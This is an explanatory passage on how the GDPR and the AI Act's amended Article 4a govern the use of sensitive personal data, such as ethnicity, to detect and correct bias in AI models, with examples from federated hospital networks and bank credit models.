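In the European Union, the main limit on using sensitive attributes is Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which prohibits using special categories of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories, listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's annotated *Article 4a*, include ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. A bank therefore needs an exception to check its model for bias by ethnicity, but only an ordinary legal basis to check it for bias by sex.

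The AI Act originally created such an exception for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced it with a broader one, Article 4a, which also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, as well as providers and users of other AI systems and models. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

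Using the data must be strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. For systems that aren't high-risk, and for organisations that only use a high-risk system, the possible bias must also be likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause illegal discrimination. In every case, the organisation has to meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
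- The organisation limits reuse of the data and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures.
- It controls and documents access, and only authorised people can see the data.
- It does not transmit the data to other parties or let them access it.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or at the end of the retention period if that comes first.
- It records why using the data was necessary.

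The broader exception is useful in a federation because the hospitals that hold the patients' records can now check how the shared model treats their own patients, even if they are not its provider. However, Article 4a does not require the newly covered organisations to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems must do so, but many of their deadlines have moved to 2027 and 2028, as the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains.

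In January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) had asked for such limits, recommending that this processing be limited to what is strictly necessary and that its scope be clearly defined, according to the National Law Review. A separate proposal would change the GDPR itself. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that EU member states agreed their position on it on 21 October 2026. In mid-November, *Digitaler Omnibus*, a collection of articles on netzpolitik.org, still described the changes as planned.

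The European Union briefing quoted at the start, which the EDPS published with Spain's data protection authority in June 2025, lists safer processing of special categories of data among the advantages of federated learning. The briefing also lists the accuracy and bias of the model's output among the challenges it poses compared with centralised training.

Article 4a fits some fairness methods better than others. A hospital that reweighs its own records keeps the sensitive data on its own systems and can afterwards delete the copy it made for reweighing. Closing a global gap under the article is harder because the clients have to share something. Noisy totals probably meet the condition on transmission if nobody can trace them to a person. It is less clear whether secret shares do. Each server's numbers reveal nothing alone, but combining the numbers from two servers would reveal a patient's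 ethnicity.

The duty to delete is a bigger obstacle for methods that set a separate cutoff for each group. The decision-maker needs to know every new applicant's group for as long as the model is in use, so a bank that used separate cutoffs by ethnicity would keep needing ethnicity data. Predicting the missing attribute also has legal limits. According to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Act bans systems that use biometric data to infer individual people's race, among other characteristics. The ban does not cover labelling lawfully acquired datasets, and a federation that guessed patients' race from their photographs would have to stay within that exception.
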